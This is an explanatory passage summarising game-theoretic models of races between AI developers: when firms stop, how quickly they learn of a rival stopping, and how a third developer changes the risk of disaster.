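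If each firm in their model can see at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond level 3.5 in the example above. Once both have reached that level, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues. Each firm may then prefer to keep going for as long as the other does, even though this makes a disaster certain in the end. In the 1983 models, by contrast, better visibility helps the leader make its rival give up.

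A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways out of the race, in an example where a disaster would come after one year on average if the firms kept advancing. One firm can stop and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date. For each option, the next table gives the minimum probability a firm must assign to its rival being willing to stop, calculated from their formulas.

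| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | To stop first | To stop on an agreed date |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 17% | 9% |
| Three months | 6% | 29% |

If each firm can learn sooner that its rival has stopped, stopping first is less risky, because a willing rival will soon follow. But an agreed date for stopping together becomes harder to keep, because each firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If AI developers could monitor each other's training closely, they might therefore find it easier to stop after another firm has stopped than to keep a promise to stop together.

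A third developer usually makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the top two. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team reduces the average gap from a third of the range of possible capabilities to a quarter. A third team can instead reduce the danger if teams know only their own capabilities, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. In the model's example, this happens when capabilities range from 0 to more than about 5.

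Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping under perfect visibility extends to any number of firms, since each firm that stops can count on the remaining ones to respond. But in the example, when three tied firms share the market, each has two thirds of it left to win, compared with half when there are two, so the level at which they all stop rises from 3.5 to about 3.9.

A third developer makes it harder for a leader to make its advantage permanent. If each follower has an independent 20% chance of finding a method that puts it ahead, the chance that at least one of two followers will find one is 36%. Driving out the nearest rival is also no longer enough, because the next one may be only a few months behind. But a leader that can stop one follower by buying up scarce chips may stop the others at the same time.
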